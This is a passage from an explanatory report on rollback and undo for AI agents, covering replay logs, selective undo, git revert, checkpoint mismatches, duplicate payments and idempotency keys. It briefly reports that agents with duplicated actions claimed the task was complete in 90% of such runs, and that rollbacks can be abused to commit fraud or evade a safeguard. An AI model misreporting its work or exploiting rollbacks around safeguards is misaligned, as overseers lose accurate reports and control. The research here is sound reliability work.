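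The replay works because the log records what users wanted, not what the server did. A proxy in front of the server turns each request into one of 13 "verbs", such as delivering a message or renaming a folder. If a misconfigured server rejects a message, the message is still in the log, and the repaired server can deliver it. Each verb identifies messages and folders by permanent names, because the server's numbering may change after a repair.

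Replay can contradict what people have already seen. If the corrected spam filter removes a message that a user read yesterday, the message seems to vanish. The log therefore keeps a copy or fingerprint of what each user was shown, and the software compares it with the result of the replay. It ignores differences that nobody saw, since most of these are improvements. For the rest, Brown and Patterson devised several responses:

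- If a message has changed or disappeared, the software puts a note in the user's mailbox to apologise and explain.
- If a user deleted a message after reading a version that the repair has changed, the software can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.
- If the server can't deliver a message, the software tells the sender at once but keeps the message for retrying, typically for four hours. Once it has sent a final rejection, it never delivers the message, because the sender may have acted on the rejection.

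Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic from 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. Recording added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mainly because their storage system could not restore an old snapshot without destroying newer ones, so they had to copy files instead. The storage system's own restore took 8 seconds.

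Replay was the weak point, running only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic. Repeating half an hour of work took about 23 minutes. At that load, if a mistake were found after a full day, replaying the day's work would take more than 18 hours. Most of the delay came from opening a new connection for every verb, which better software could avoid. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with human participants and found benefits for dependability and behaviour that needed improvement.

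### Repeating only the affected actions

The email proxy records only requests that arrive through the mail protocols. As Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), point out, an intruder who guesses the administrator's password can log in another way and leave no trace in that log. Their system, Retro, records activity in the operating system instead. It builds a graph of files, processes and the actions that connect them, and it uses the graph to avoid replaying everything:

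1. The administrator identifies the first bad action, and Retro returns the files it changed to their earlier versions.
2. Retro finds the later actions that used those files, and compares what each one read at the time with what it would read now.
3. If the two match, Retro leaves the action alone. If they differ, it restores the files that the action changed and runs the action again with the corrected input.
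4. It repeats the comparison for anything that those actions affected in turn.

In one of the researchers' examples, an intruder adds an account to the password file, which the computer reads at every login. Alice's login depended only on her own entry, which the intruder didn't touch, so Retro doesn't repeat it. After a real attack in which an intruder changed the administrator's password, the comparison reduced the repair from 430 processes and 274 files to one process and four files.

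Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks: two they recorded on a decoy server, two they designed to be difficult, and six from earlier research. Retro removed the attackers' changes and kept the legitimate ones in every case. Six repairs needed no help, and in two the administrator only had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker. In the other two, users had to redo work by hand. In one of these, the attacker had replaced the program that handles logins, so every later session was suspect, and Retro couldn't repeat what people had typed on other computers.

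Retro's recording slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35%, and the most demanding workloads by 89% to 127%, though a spare processor core reduced the slowdown considerably. Retro also needs the operating system's kernel and the logs to be intact, and someone must notice the attack before Retro deletes the relevant logs to free space. It repairs only one machine, but in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich describe an early prototype that extends the method to attacks that spread between machines.

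Retro's method suits the invoice script, which always produces the same totals from the same rates. It works less well when the affected action was an agent's decision, because calling the model again may produce a different action even with the same input. LogAct logs the model's replies, so a restarted agent can rebuild its conversation exactly. But a reply based on the wrong totals may not suit the corrected ones, so reusing it could bring the mistake back. Either a person has to review such decisions or the agent has to make them again.

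### What 27 out of 435 means

*Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, which suggests that few researchers have carried these ideas over to agents. The survey searched four databases of research papers, mostly for work from 2023 to June 2026, and labelled each work with the stages of an agent's memory that it addresses. It found 269 works on retrieving stored information and 88 on auditing how an agent used it. By this count, research on explaining what an agent did is about three times as common as research on reversing it.

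The exact number is uncertain. When a second person independently labelled 236 of the works, at least one of the two labellers marked 19 as having rollback, but they agreed on only 11. The total also combines three different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. According to the survey, the last is rarer than the total suggests. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds after stored data has been corrupted, or what it costs.

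The survey probably didn't miss many rollback systems for lack of searching, because most of its search rounds targeted rollback and related subjects. However, its 435 works include surveys, benchmarks and decades-old psychology papers, which could hardly have a rollback mechanism. The 6% figure therefore describes a research literature, and the share of agent products with some form of undo may be much higher. Many coding agents, for example, have a rewind command.

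### Storage and privacy

| System | What it logs | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| LogAct | The agent's steps | 80 KB for a 30-second task, including 70 KB of standing instructions |
| Brown and Patterson's email server | Users' requests and incoming mail | About 0.45 GB a day per 1,000 users |
| Retro, conference website | Actions and the links between them | About 4 GB a day |
| Retro, heaviest workloads | Actions and the links between them | 100–150 GB a day |

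A log of an agent's steps takes up almost no storage, but the size of a reversible log depends on how much data the agent changes. The old values of 400 invoice rows might take a few hundred kilobytes, while an agent that edits large videos could fill a disk. In that case, the log can point to a copy-on-write snapshot instead of storing the old file.

Retro saves space by storing only a fingerprint of the data a program read. Retro can use the fingerprint to check whether the program would now read different data, but it can't restore a file from the fingerprint, so it also needs file snapshots.

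Old values can be more sensitive than the rest of the log. They may include a customer's previous address or a record that the company deleted on request. Kim and colleagues warn that Retro's logs may contain passwords and encryption keys that the computer would not otherwise save to disk. They suggest encrypting the logs, so an administrator must enter a password before starting a repair.

If nobody can alter the log, nobody can remove a customer's data from it either, and *Always-On Agents* found no work that settles whether protecting the log or protecting the customer should take priority. The company can avoid much of the problem by keeping old values in a separate store, perhaps for 90 days, and having the permanent log refer to them by number. It could also encrypt each customer's old values with a different key. Destroying a customer's key would make their data unreadable without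 changing the log, but the company could then no longer use those values to undo a mistake.

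## Undoing one party's changes in a shared environment

Software with a reversible log can undo one agent's changes and leave everyone else's in place. The result may not make sense if people or other agents have since built on those changes.

Suppose a company keeps a quote for 50 chairs in a shared workbook, which several people and agents edit during one morning:

| Time | Who | Change |
|---|---|---|
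| 10:00 | Pricing agent | Raises the price of a chair from $100 to $120 |
| 10:20 | Sales clerk | Types in a discount of $12 a chair, intending 10% off |
| 10:30 | Delivery clerk | Corrects the customer's address |
| 10:40 | Reporting agent | Copies the total, $5,400, into a sales report on another sheet |

At 11:00 a manager notices that the price should have stayed at $100. Restoring the 9:59 version of the workbook would correct the price but erase the discount and the new address. Undoing the last action would remove only the total from the report. Selective undo reverses one party's changes, here the pricing agent's, and keeps later changes made by others.

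### Three ways to undo the price

The software could undo only the price, undo everything that depends on it, or stop and ask.

| Policy | Price | Discount | Total in quote | Total in report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo only the price | $100 | $12 | $4,400 | $5,400 |
| Undo everything that depends on it | $100 | None | $5,000 | Blank |
| Stop and ask, before anyone answers | $120 | $12 | $5,400 | $5,400 |
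| What the company wants | $100 | $10 | $4,500 | $4,500 |

Undoing only the price change turns a 10% discount into 12% and leaves the report out of date. Also undoing everything that depends on it removes a discount that the sales clerk may already have promised the customer. Asking the clerk, who knows that the discount was meant to be 10%, can produce the right answer. But the quote stays wrong until the clerk replies, and someone might send it to the customer before then.

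If the clerk had entered the discount as a formula, correcting the price would also have corrected the discount and the quote's total. The report would still be wrong, because the reporting agent copied a number instead of linking to the cell.

A reasonable default is to undo a change automatically if nothing depends on it, and otherwise to ask. Until someone answers, the software can mark the quote as not ready to send.

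### When two changes are independent

Researchers studied this problem in the 1990s for group editors, in which several people edit a document at once. *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, by Prakash and Knister, describes software that keeps a list of every operation in order. To undo an earlier operation, the software tries to move it to the end of the list, past each later one.

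Suppose one user performs operation *A* on a document in state *S*, and another then performs *B*. The operations are independent if the software can swap them, with adjustments, and get the same result:

*S* · *A* · *B* = *S* · *B*′ · *A*′

*B*′ is the form *B* would have taken if *A* had never happened. The software then runs the inverse of *A*′, which leaves the document in the state *S* · *B*′, as though only the second user had edited it. If the software can't swap *A* and *B*, they conflict, and it can't undo *A* without also undoing *B*.

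Undoing even a simple edit may require an adjustment if someone else has since changed the text. Suppose one user inserts "x" at position 4 of "abcd", making "abcxd", and another user then inserts "y" at the start, making "yabcxd". To undo the first insertion, the software has to delete the character at position 5, because position 4 now holds "c".

Berlage, in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, takes a simpler approach that uses only the command and the document's current state. Berlage argues that users find this more natural because the result doesn't depend on what happened between the command and its undo. Prakash and Knister criticise an earlier scheme by Berlage and a colleague, using the example of a circle with a radius of 6. One user doubles the radius to 12, then another sets it to 4. If the first user's undo halves the current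 radius, the circle shrinks to 2, a radius it never had before. If both users undo their changes, the radius ends up as 6 or 12, depending on who undoes first.

Deciding which edits should count as conflicting is hard. Prakash and Knister's editing software at first treated changes to neighbouring characters as conflicts. If Ann deleted a phrase one character at a time and Bob then typed next to the gap, Ann couldn't restore any of it. Looser rules allowed the undo but could restore "abcd" as "acbd". Recording a more precise position for each edit solved this. But Yu (2016) wrote in *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor* that after nearly three decades of work, collaborative editing still had no practical support for selective undo.

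The price and the discount are in different cells, so a rule that compares only the cells each person changed finds no conflict. Prakash and Knister describe a similar case, in which one author rewrites a paper's abstract and another reads it before editing a different section. They endorse the principle in Abowd and Dix's *Giving undo attention* that software shouldn't block an undo if the user could get the same result by ordinary editing. Under this principle, the manager should be able to reset the price, but someone still has to correct the discount.

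*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes recording what each agent reads as well as what it writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. Under this rule, the discount depends on the price, but the address does not. Cancelling a task would undo its changes and any tasks that read them, though an agent could sometimes repair the affected work instead. The proposal resembles the provenance graphs described earlier and shares their weakness, which is that a person can read a price without leaving a record.

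### Git's revert command

Developers already use a form of selective undo, `git revert`. It applies the opposite of a chosen commit's changes to the current files and records the result as a new commit. Later commits stay in place, and the history shows both the original change and its reversal.

Suppose an agent's commit changes a line in `prices.py` from `CHAIR = 100` to `CHAIR = 120`, and a developer later reverts it. The result depends on what a colleague has done since:

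- **Edited a distant part of the file.** Git restores the old price and keeps the colleague's edit.
- **Changed the same line to `CHAIR = 125`.** Git reports a conflict and stops. The developer chooses a value and runs `git revert --continue`, or cancels with `git revert --abort`.
- **Added `DISCOUNT = 12` to another file.** Git restores the old price without reporting a conflict, and the discount is now too large.

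Git compares lines of text, so it can't detect the third problem, but a test that checks the discount as a percentage of the price would detect it.

Reverting a merged branch affects later merges of that branch. According to Git's manual, they bring in only changes from commits that were not part of the reverted merge. If the agent adds a fix to its branch and the developer merges it again, Git brings in the fix but not the agent's original work.

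### When undoing one agent's work reverts another's

Restoring a file from a coding agent's checkpoint discards everything written in it since, including other agents' work.

A Cursor user reported in the thread *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent* that, with several agents open, undoing one agent's changes also undid those of all the others. The user was running version 2.0.34, from October 2025. Cursor replied that this appeared to be a "critical regression" and suggested trying version 2.0.40. The thread closed without anyone confirming a fix. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the report in a survey of problems in 12 agent frameworks.

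In August 2026, another user complained in *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask* that reverting one chat's work also reverted other chats' changes. Cursor explained that its local agents share one working folder, and that reverting a chat restores that chat's saved copies of files, which can overwrite other agents' changes to the same files. Cursor called this a known limitation and gave no date for a fix. This doesn't fully explain the 2025 report, in which the agents had edited different documents, so that may have been a separate bug.

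Cursor can also undo too little. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, it acknowledged that reverting to a checkpoint can miss changes made by subagents.

The user in the 2026 thread asked for a preview that would show when another task had changed the same files and let them choose what to keep. Cursor said it would consider the idea. Hermes already takes a simpler approach by default and skips any file that no longer matches what its editing tools last wrote.

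### Giving each agent its own copy

Cursor advises users to give parallel agents separate worktrees or branches. Each worktree normally has its own Git branch. If an agent's work is bad, the developer can delete its branch before merging without losing anyone else's work. After the merge, the developer has to undo the agent's changes with `git revert`.

Agents often work on the same project at the same time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) from coding agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's pull request. In the paper's own replay of 716 pairs of such requests, 167 pairs had textual conflicts. Pairs from different agents were deliberately over-sampled, so this conflict rate doesn't apply to agents' pull requests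 in general.

Separate copies make these conflicts visible. In a test from *Aegis OS* (2026), three agents wrote directly to the same files, and in all ten trials one agent's edit silently replaced another's on the same line. When each agent had its own copy, the merge software detected the conflict every time. In another test, the changes merged cleanly but produced code that wouldn't compile, for example because one agent had renamed a function that another's code still used. Combining the changes in one agent's private copy and compiling the result there, before changing the shared files, caught all ten of these cases.

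Detecting a conflict is easier than resolving it. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of coding tasks that conflict but can both be satisfied. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that knew both requirements solved 62% of the pairs. Two agents working in parallel, each knowing only its own requirement, solved 16%. Telling the agents about each other didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the difference. The agents often discussed the right things, but they often read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Since the agent that knew both requirements did much better, whoever merges the branches should know what each agent was asked to do.

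Agents can avoid some conflicts by claiming files before editing them. *AgentRoom* (2026) reports no conflicts in meaning in its main tests of this method, compared with 5–10% for an earlier system in which agents edited the same text simultaneously. Another option is to run conflicting tasks one after the other. In one of Mraz and colleagues' tests, running only the conflicting tasks in sequence avoided the errors and was 1.23 times as fast as running every task in sequence.

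Running agents in parallel may not be worth the trouble. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three coding agents with and without parallel subagents on 354 tasks. The effect of subagents on the share of tasks completed ranged from a drop of 11.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.3, and with them the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. In some failures, subagents overwrote the main agent's work.

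### What separate folders still share

A worktree separates an agent's files, but agents on the same computer may still share other things:

- **Git branches.** Git shares its list of branches across all worktrees. An agent that deletes a branch deletes it for everyone.
- **Ports.** A port is a numbered address where a program on the computer receives requests. If two agents' web servers need the same port, the second may fail to start, and its agent may test the first agent's server by mistake.
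- **Databases.** If one agent renames a column in a shared test database, the other agent's code stops working. Giving each agent its own database branch avoids this.
- **Accounts and outside services.** If one agent replaces a shared password or deletes a test customer, the other agent loses access to it too.

Deleting an agent's Git branch does not reverse any of these effects. The developer has to separate each shared resource before the agents start, or keep a way to restore it.

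### Who may undo whose work

In group editors, people usually expect undo to reverse their own last change. Prakash and Knister's software could also undo the latest change by anyone, but this confused users because they couldn't predict which change would disappear. Undoing anyone's latest change was more useful when a group had agreed to return to an earlier version. For such cases, the software offered a mode in which one person at a time controlled editing and could undo the whole group's changes.

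Choudhary and Dewan's *A General Multi-User Undo/Redo Model* gives users more freedom to undo each other's changes. In one example, two people share a budget. One enters $1,000 for equipment, and the other undoes the entry, resetting it to zero on both screens. The paper leaves open how the right to undo a change should follow from a person's right to edit the data.

The manager's permission to edit the price is a good reason to let the manager restore it, but not enough reason to let the manager decide about the discount. The sales clerk should normally decide that, having set the discount and perhaps promised it to the customer. The workbook's owner could be allowed to overrule the clerk in an emergency.

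An agent should be able to undo its own changes but need permission to undo anyone else's. This requires the agent to have its own account. If a pricing agent edits a workbook through a sales clerk's account, the history records the agent's price and the clerk's discount under the same name, and undoing that user's changes would remove both.

### Telling people about a withdrawn change

An undo can also mislead people who relied on the old value. In Choudhary and Dewan's system, a user can withdraw a change already sent to a colleague. The value disappears from the colleague's screen, but the command stays in both users' histories, marked "Undone". The colleague can find out what happened only by looking at the history. Git's manual strongly recommends that developers who revert a commit explain why in the new commit's message, but this helps only people who read the message.

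A direct notice is safer. It should give the old and new values, the reason for the change, and any work of the recipient's that may need correcting. The sales clerk might receive this notice: "The chair price is $100 again because the increase to $120 was a mistake. You set your $12 discount when the price was $120."

The reporting agent needs a notice too, because restoring the cell doesn't remove the $5,400 total from the agent's context, and the agent might use that total again in its next report. The harness can add the notice to the context and have the agent reread the workbook before continuing. If people read the price without leaving a record, the software can't notify them, but a note beside the price would reach anyone who returns to the workbook.

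## Resuming after a rollback

Even a perfect restore can leave an agent with a mix of old and new state. If the invoice agent pays a supplier after the checkpoint and then crashes, its restored context lists the payment as pending, even though the supplier already has the money.

### The output commit problem

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in groups of programs that run on separate computers and exchange messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, defines the state of such a group as consistent if, whenever one program's state shows that it received a message, the sender's state shows that it sent the message. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint made before the message. B now has a message that A has no record of sending. Rolling B back removes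 the contradiction but may force a third program back too. If the checkpoints were badly timed, all the programs may have to return to the beginning.

This remedy works only for programs that can roll back. A printer, for example, can't erase a character it has printed. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it therefore has to make sure it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails later. Engineers call this requirement the output commit problem, and Elnozahy and colleagues credit Strom and Yemini with describing it in 1985.

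The simplest solution is to save everything relevant to disk before each output, but this slows the system down. Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes a system whose programs keep running without waiting for the disk. The system holds back only messages that are about to leave it, until it has saved everything they depend on.

Many of these systems also log incoming messages and other events they couldn't reproduce themselves, and replay them after a crash. For an agent, the log would have to include the model's replies, as LogAct's does. Zheng and colleagues point out that tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's text even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. But when the rollback is meant to undo a mistake, reusing the old replies could repeat it.

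### Five kinds of mismatch

Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which a restore can mislead an agent even when the checkpoint is intact and the restore works correctly.

A checkpoint may leave out state that the agent relies on. Suppose an agent checks a settings file for a new server and notes that the file is valid. The harness saves the note but not the file. After a crash, the system rebuilds the folder from its original template. The agent relies on its note and installs the template's version of the file, which nobody has checked.

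The harness may restore every part of the agent's state but from different moments, which leaves the state inconsistent. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, runs the tests and notes that they passed. If the harness restores the files from before the fix and the conversation from after the tests, the agent may submit the faulty code as tested.

Outside conditions may change between a checkpoint and a restore. Suppose the harness saves a list of the employees who should receive confidential documents, and one of them then leaves the company. After a restore, the agent sends the next document to everyone on the old list, including the former employee. Wu and colleagues define Γ(*s*, *W*) as 1 if the judgments in the agent's saved state *s* still hold in the outside world *W*, and 0 if they don't. The value is 1 when the harness makes the checkpoint, but it may be 0 by the time of the restore.

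Vague wording makes this more likely. In the agents' saved state, the researchers found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depends on outside circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. After a restore, "invoices due now" may refer to a different set of invoices, but "invoices due by 30 June" still means the same thing.

An agent may make different choices when it resumes after a restore. Suppose it tests a random sample of a program's features before releasing the program. The sample reveals a defect, but the agent crashes before recording the result. After the restore, it draws another sample, misses the defect and releases the program. A similar problem can arise if a person approves one plan and the agent chooses another after the restore. Wu and colleagues found that agents diverge more when the saved state does not specify what to do next, what counts as success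 or what software is installed.

After a rollback, an agent can lose track of external effects it has already caused. For example, an agent might ask a cloud service for a new access key, planning to record its identifier and cancel the old key, but crash after the service creates the key and before recording it. After the restore, the agent requests and receives a second key, and manages only that one. The first key stays active and untracked, as it would have even if the agent had never requested another.

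Wu et al. and Zheng et al. both show that people can also cause such mismatches deliberately, to commit fraud or get around a safeguard.

### How common the mismatches are

To measure this, Wu and colleagues took 241 command-line tasks from TerminalBench and 106 tasks from AgentBench that involve operating systems, databases or a simulated household. They ran all 347 tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs, using the model DeepSeek-v4 throughout. After each run, they picked one of its checkpoints at random, restored it with the system's own rollback feature and repeated the relevant later steps three times to look for different choices.

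Two of the systems, LangGraph and CrewAI, are toolkits for building agents and save only the harness's record of the work. The table gives the share of runs in which each mismatch occurred.

| System | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed conditions | Different choices | Forgotten effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
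| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

The first two columns mostly follow from what each system saves. LangGraph and CrewAI leave out the project files, so state was often missing, but everything they do save comes from the same moment. Hermes and Cline save the files too, but don't always restore them together with the matching part of the conversation. For example, Hermes returns the files to the chosen checkpoint but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, however old the checkpoint is. E2B saves the whole sandbox at once and had neither problem, but it can't stop things outside the sandbox from changing or make the model repeat its choices.

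The researchers counted a mismatch if it affected something that could change the outcome of the task, whether or not the agent then did any harm. These figures therefore don't mean that two thirds of rollbacks end badly. The researchers also warn against using the table to rank the systems, because the systems make checkpoints at different times. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call.

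The 2.3% rate for forgotten effects reflects the choice of tasks more than the size of the danger. Most of the tasks involve local files, practice databases or simulated rooms, and few send anything lasting to an outside service. An agent that pays invoices all day has far more opportunities to forget a payment. When the researchers checked the results by hand, they also found that their software had missed about one in ten forgotten effects, though it had made almost no errors on the other kinds of cases.

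### Recording an action before or after it

Whether a harness records an action before or after taking it, a crash between the two steps leaves the record wrong. If it records a payment after making it, the crash leaves a forgotten effect, a payment without a record, and the agent may pay again. If it records the payment first, the crash leaves a record of a payment that never took place, and the supplier gets nothing.

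Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows: 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources such as cloud servers. They caused a failure between the two steps, restored the latest checkpoint and let the agent continue. Recording after the action led to errors in 90 of the 96 workflows, and recording before it led to errors in 93. The results show that a crash between the two steps nearly always causes an error, whichever order the harness uses. Because every failure was deliberately placed there, the tests don't measure how often real agents crash at that point.

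Recording the action before and after it happens, as LogAct does, works better. A restored agent that finds a payment started but not confirmed can then look it up with the bank, if the bank allows that. The log has to be outside the checkpoint, or the rollback would erase both entries.

### Paying $500 twice

Zheng and colleagues work through a case in which the bank has its own protection against double payments, and it fails. It can happen by accident:

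1. The harness saves a checkpoint while a $500 payment is pending.
2. The agent makes up a random reference, A, and sends the payment with it. The bank pays and remembers A.
3. The agent asks another service for a receipt. The reply is garbled, and the agent crashes before the harness has saved anything new.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint. The agent's context no longer contains the payment or reference A.
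5. The agent makes up a new reference, B, and sends the payment again. The bank has never seen B, so it pays another $500.

The recipient now has $1,000. The mistake is hard to spot in the bank's records, because they show two ordinary payments with different references.

The researchers tested this with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejects payments with repeated references. All 10 trials with a restore produced a double payment, and none of the 10 trials without one did. The sample is small and covers one model, but the difference is too large to be chance. The researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials show what happens after a restore to that point, not how often such restores occur.

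They also collected complaints about 12 agent frameworks and found that none ensures that an outside action happens exactly once. CrewAI users reported emails being sent again, and users of n8n, a tool for automating office work, reported repeated charges after a retry. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that the framework can rerun completed steps and said that its architecture makes this hard to fix. The complaints show that repeated actions are a common problem, but some of the others involve no rollback, so restores do not cause all of the duplicates.

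### Why the key has to survive the rollback

The bank's reference is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and not act twice. Stripe, a payment company, handles these keys in a typical way. When a request reuses a key, Stripe returns the original result without charging again if the details match the earlier request, and rejects the new request if they differ.

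An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if both attempts use the same key. An ordinary program that retries a request can send an exact copy, including the key. A restored agent writes the request again, and if it also generates a new key, the service will treat the request as a new payment.

One solution is to compute the key from the action. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use this formula:

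*k* = hash(agent, type of action, details, time period)

A hash turns any input into a short code, and the same input always gives the same code. If the key is a hash of the payment details and the period, a restored agent that repeats a payment within that period sends the same key, even though it has no record of the first attempt.

The formula can fail after a rollback. If the agent writes "Invoice 1042" in the payment note the first time and "Payment for invoice 1042" the second time, the keys will differ. They will also differ if the restore comes in a later time period. If a customer owes the same amount twice, two identical payments in one period would share a key, and the service would drop the second.

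A key is safer if it is based on something that exists before the agent starts and that no rollback changes, such as the invoice number. Every attempt to pay invoice 1042 then has the same key, however the agent words the request. The harness should attach the key so that the model can't replace it. The service also has to store its keys long enough. If it deletes them after a day, they won't prevent a second payment when someone rolls the agent back a week later.

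Many services don't accept keys. For these, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a proxy that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, the proxy would return the earlier result without repeating the action. If the purpose differed, as with a payment to someone else, the proxy would block the request until someone confirmed that the agent should act differently this time.

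This would catch the payment with the reworded note, which a computed key would miss. But the researchers hadn't built ACRFence when they published, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request. Two genuine $500 payments to the same supplier would be a hard case for it.

### When the agent doesn't know whether an action worked

An agent can also lose track of a payment without crashing. The bank may carry out a request but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models handle such faults in 25,930 runs with simulated billing, email and other services.

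When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, six leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had worked before trying again. When the request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked before it had taken effect, found nothing and sent it again.

Li proves that checking alone can't rule out duplicate payments. Suppose that whenever the first payment never went through, the agent finishes the job within an hour by sending a second one. If the first payment is instead two hours late, the agent sees the same evidence during that hour, so it sends the second payment and both go through. Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In a test with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

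Being able to check even made duplicate actions more common. When a fault hid a completed or delayed action, agents that could immediately look up the result duplicated the action in 28% of runs. The figure was 13% when the service offered no way to check, because the agents usually asked a person instead.

Keys worked much better. When Li let every service accept them, agents attached one in 98% of runs without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. For the delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In two cases the model made up a new key for the retry, and both times the action happened twice.

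None of these runs involved a rollback, and the agents still had the first attempt in their context. A restored agent doesn't, so it has no reason to check. The 0.5% therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who restores checkpoints. Users can't count on the agent to report the problem either, since in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### How much recovery adds to ordinary skill

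An agent may fail after a fault because it can't recover, or because it couldn't have done the task anyway. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two by running each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. Their measure of recovery counts only the pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeeded ÷ pairs in which the normal run succeeded

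The main study used 12 office and software tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure. In every faulty run, a change took effect but the confirmation got lost. Agents succeeded in 2,406 of the 2,880 normal runs (83.5%). They also succeeded in the faulty version of 1,124 of those 2,406 runs, a recovery rate of 46.7%.

The main study used two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the researchers later repeated it with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The table gives the recovery rates for different ways of handling the fault.

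| Models | Success without a fault | Recovery: plain retry | Recovery: keys where services accept them | Recovery: keys on every service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small Llama models | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 | 79.2% | 21.5% | 33.2% | 97.2% |

The stronger models recovered less often, which seems to contradict Li's finding that leading models almost never repeat an action after a lost reply. The retry method probably explains most of the difference. In *UndoBench*, plain retry means sending a failed call again up to three times after any error, which gives a careful model little chance to check first. Li also tested automatic retries, which cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

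Keys helped only modestly at first because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that accepts them. Neither improvement was statistically significant after correction. Once every service accepted keys, duplicates disappeared. Most of the 21 remaining failures occurred because the model gave an empty or invalid reply before calling any tool.

A key can stop a service from repeating one call, but it doesn't finish or reverse a series of changes that stops halfway. On four multi-step tasks, Sah and colleagues also interrupted the change itself. Neither plain retry nor keys recovered any of those runs, while checking before retrying recovered 26%.

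Sah and colleagues excluded checkpoint-based undo from *UndoBench* because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service.

### Rolling back an agent's memory

Some agents also keep a long-term memory of facts that they carry from one conversation to the next. If the invoice agent has saved the wrong tax rate there, rewinding the conversation may not remove it. Google's toolkit for building agents, for example, can rewind a session but does not change information stored for the user or the whole application.

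*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds version control to that toolkit. The system saves a copy of the entire memory each time the agent writes to it, with a short description of what changed. The user can then ask in plain language to go back, for instance to before the conversation about the new tax rate. The system searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, then restores the version that fits best.

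The system's weak point is picking the right version. On LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations, it chose the intended version for 20.5% of requests, and that version was among its top five for 38.9%. A wrong choice can be serious, because the system deletes all later versions after a rollback. Users can avoid the search by giving a version number. Showing them the chosen version before restoring it would also help.

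Restoring the memory works better than telling the model to ignore what it has learned since. The researchers asked questions about the earlier state and scored the answers from 0 to 100% by how closely they matched the correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.1% after a restore, 28.9% when it instead received relevant passages from the full memory, and 2.3% when it was only told to answer as though the later conversations had never happened. The study used only small models, and a stronger one might follow that instruction better.

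Su and colleagues reverse only changes to the agent's memory, so a rollback can make the agent forget an action whose effects remain. If the agent's only record of paying invoice 1042 is a note in its memory, restoring last week's version removes the note but doesn't reverse the payment. The company should therefore keep its list of payments, emails and other lasting actions outside everything that a rollback restores. Before a restored agent continues, the harness can add every entry made since the checkpoint to the agent's context.

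## Effects on other people and outside services

A company can use a list of an agent's payments, emails and other lasting actions to see what a rollback has left in place. Its options for dealing with each one often depend on someone else, such as a bank, a platform, a customer or a court.

### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions by what it would take to reverse them. They consider users who change their request while the agent is working, for instance by asking for an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent a proposal for an indoor dinner.

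| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Doesn't change the world | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, setting a flag | Usually small |
| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | Always more than zero |
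| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Making a payment that has settled, deleting the only copy of some data | The user can't get everything they now want |

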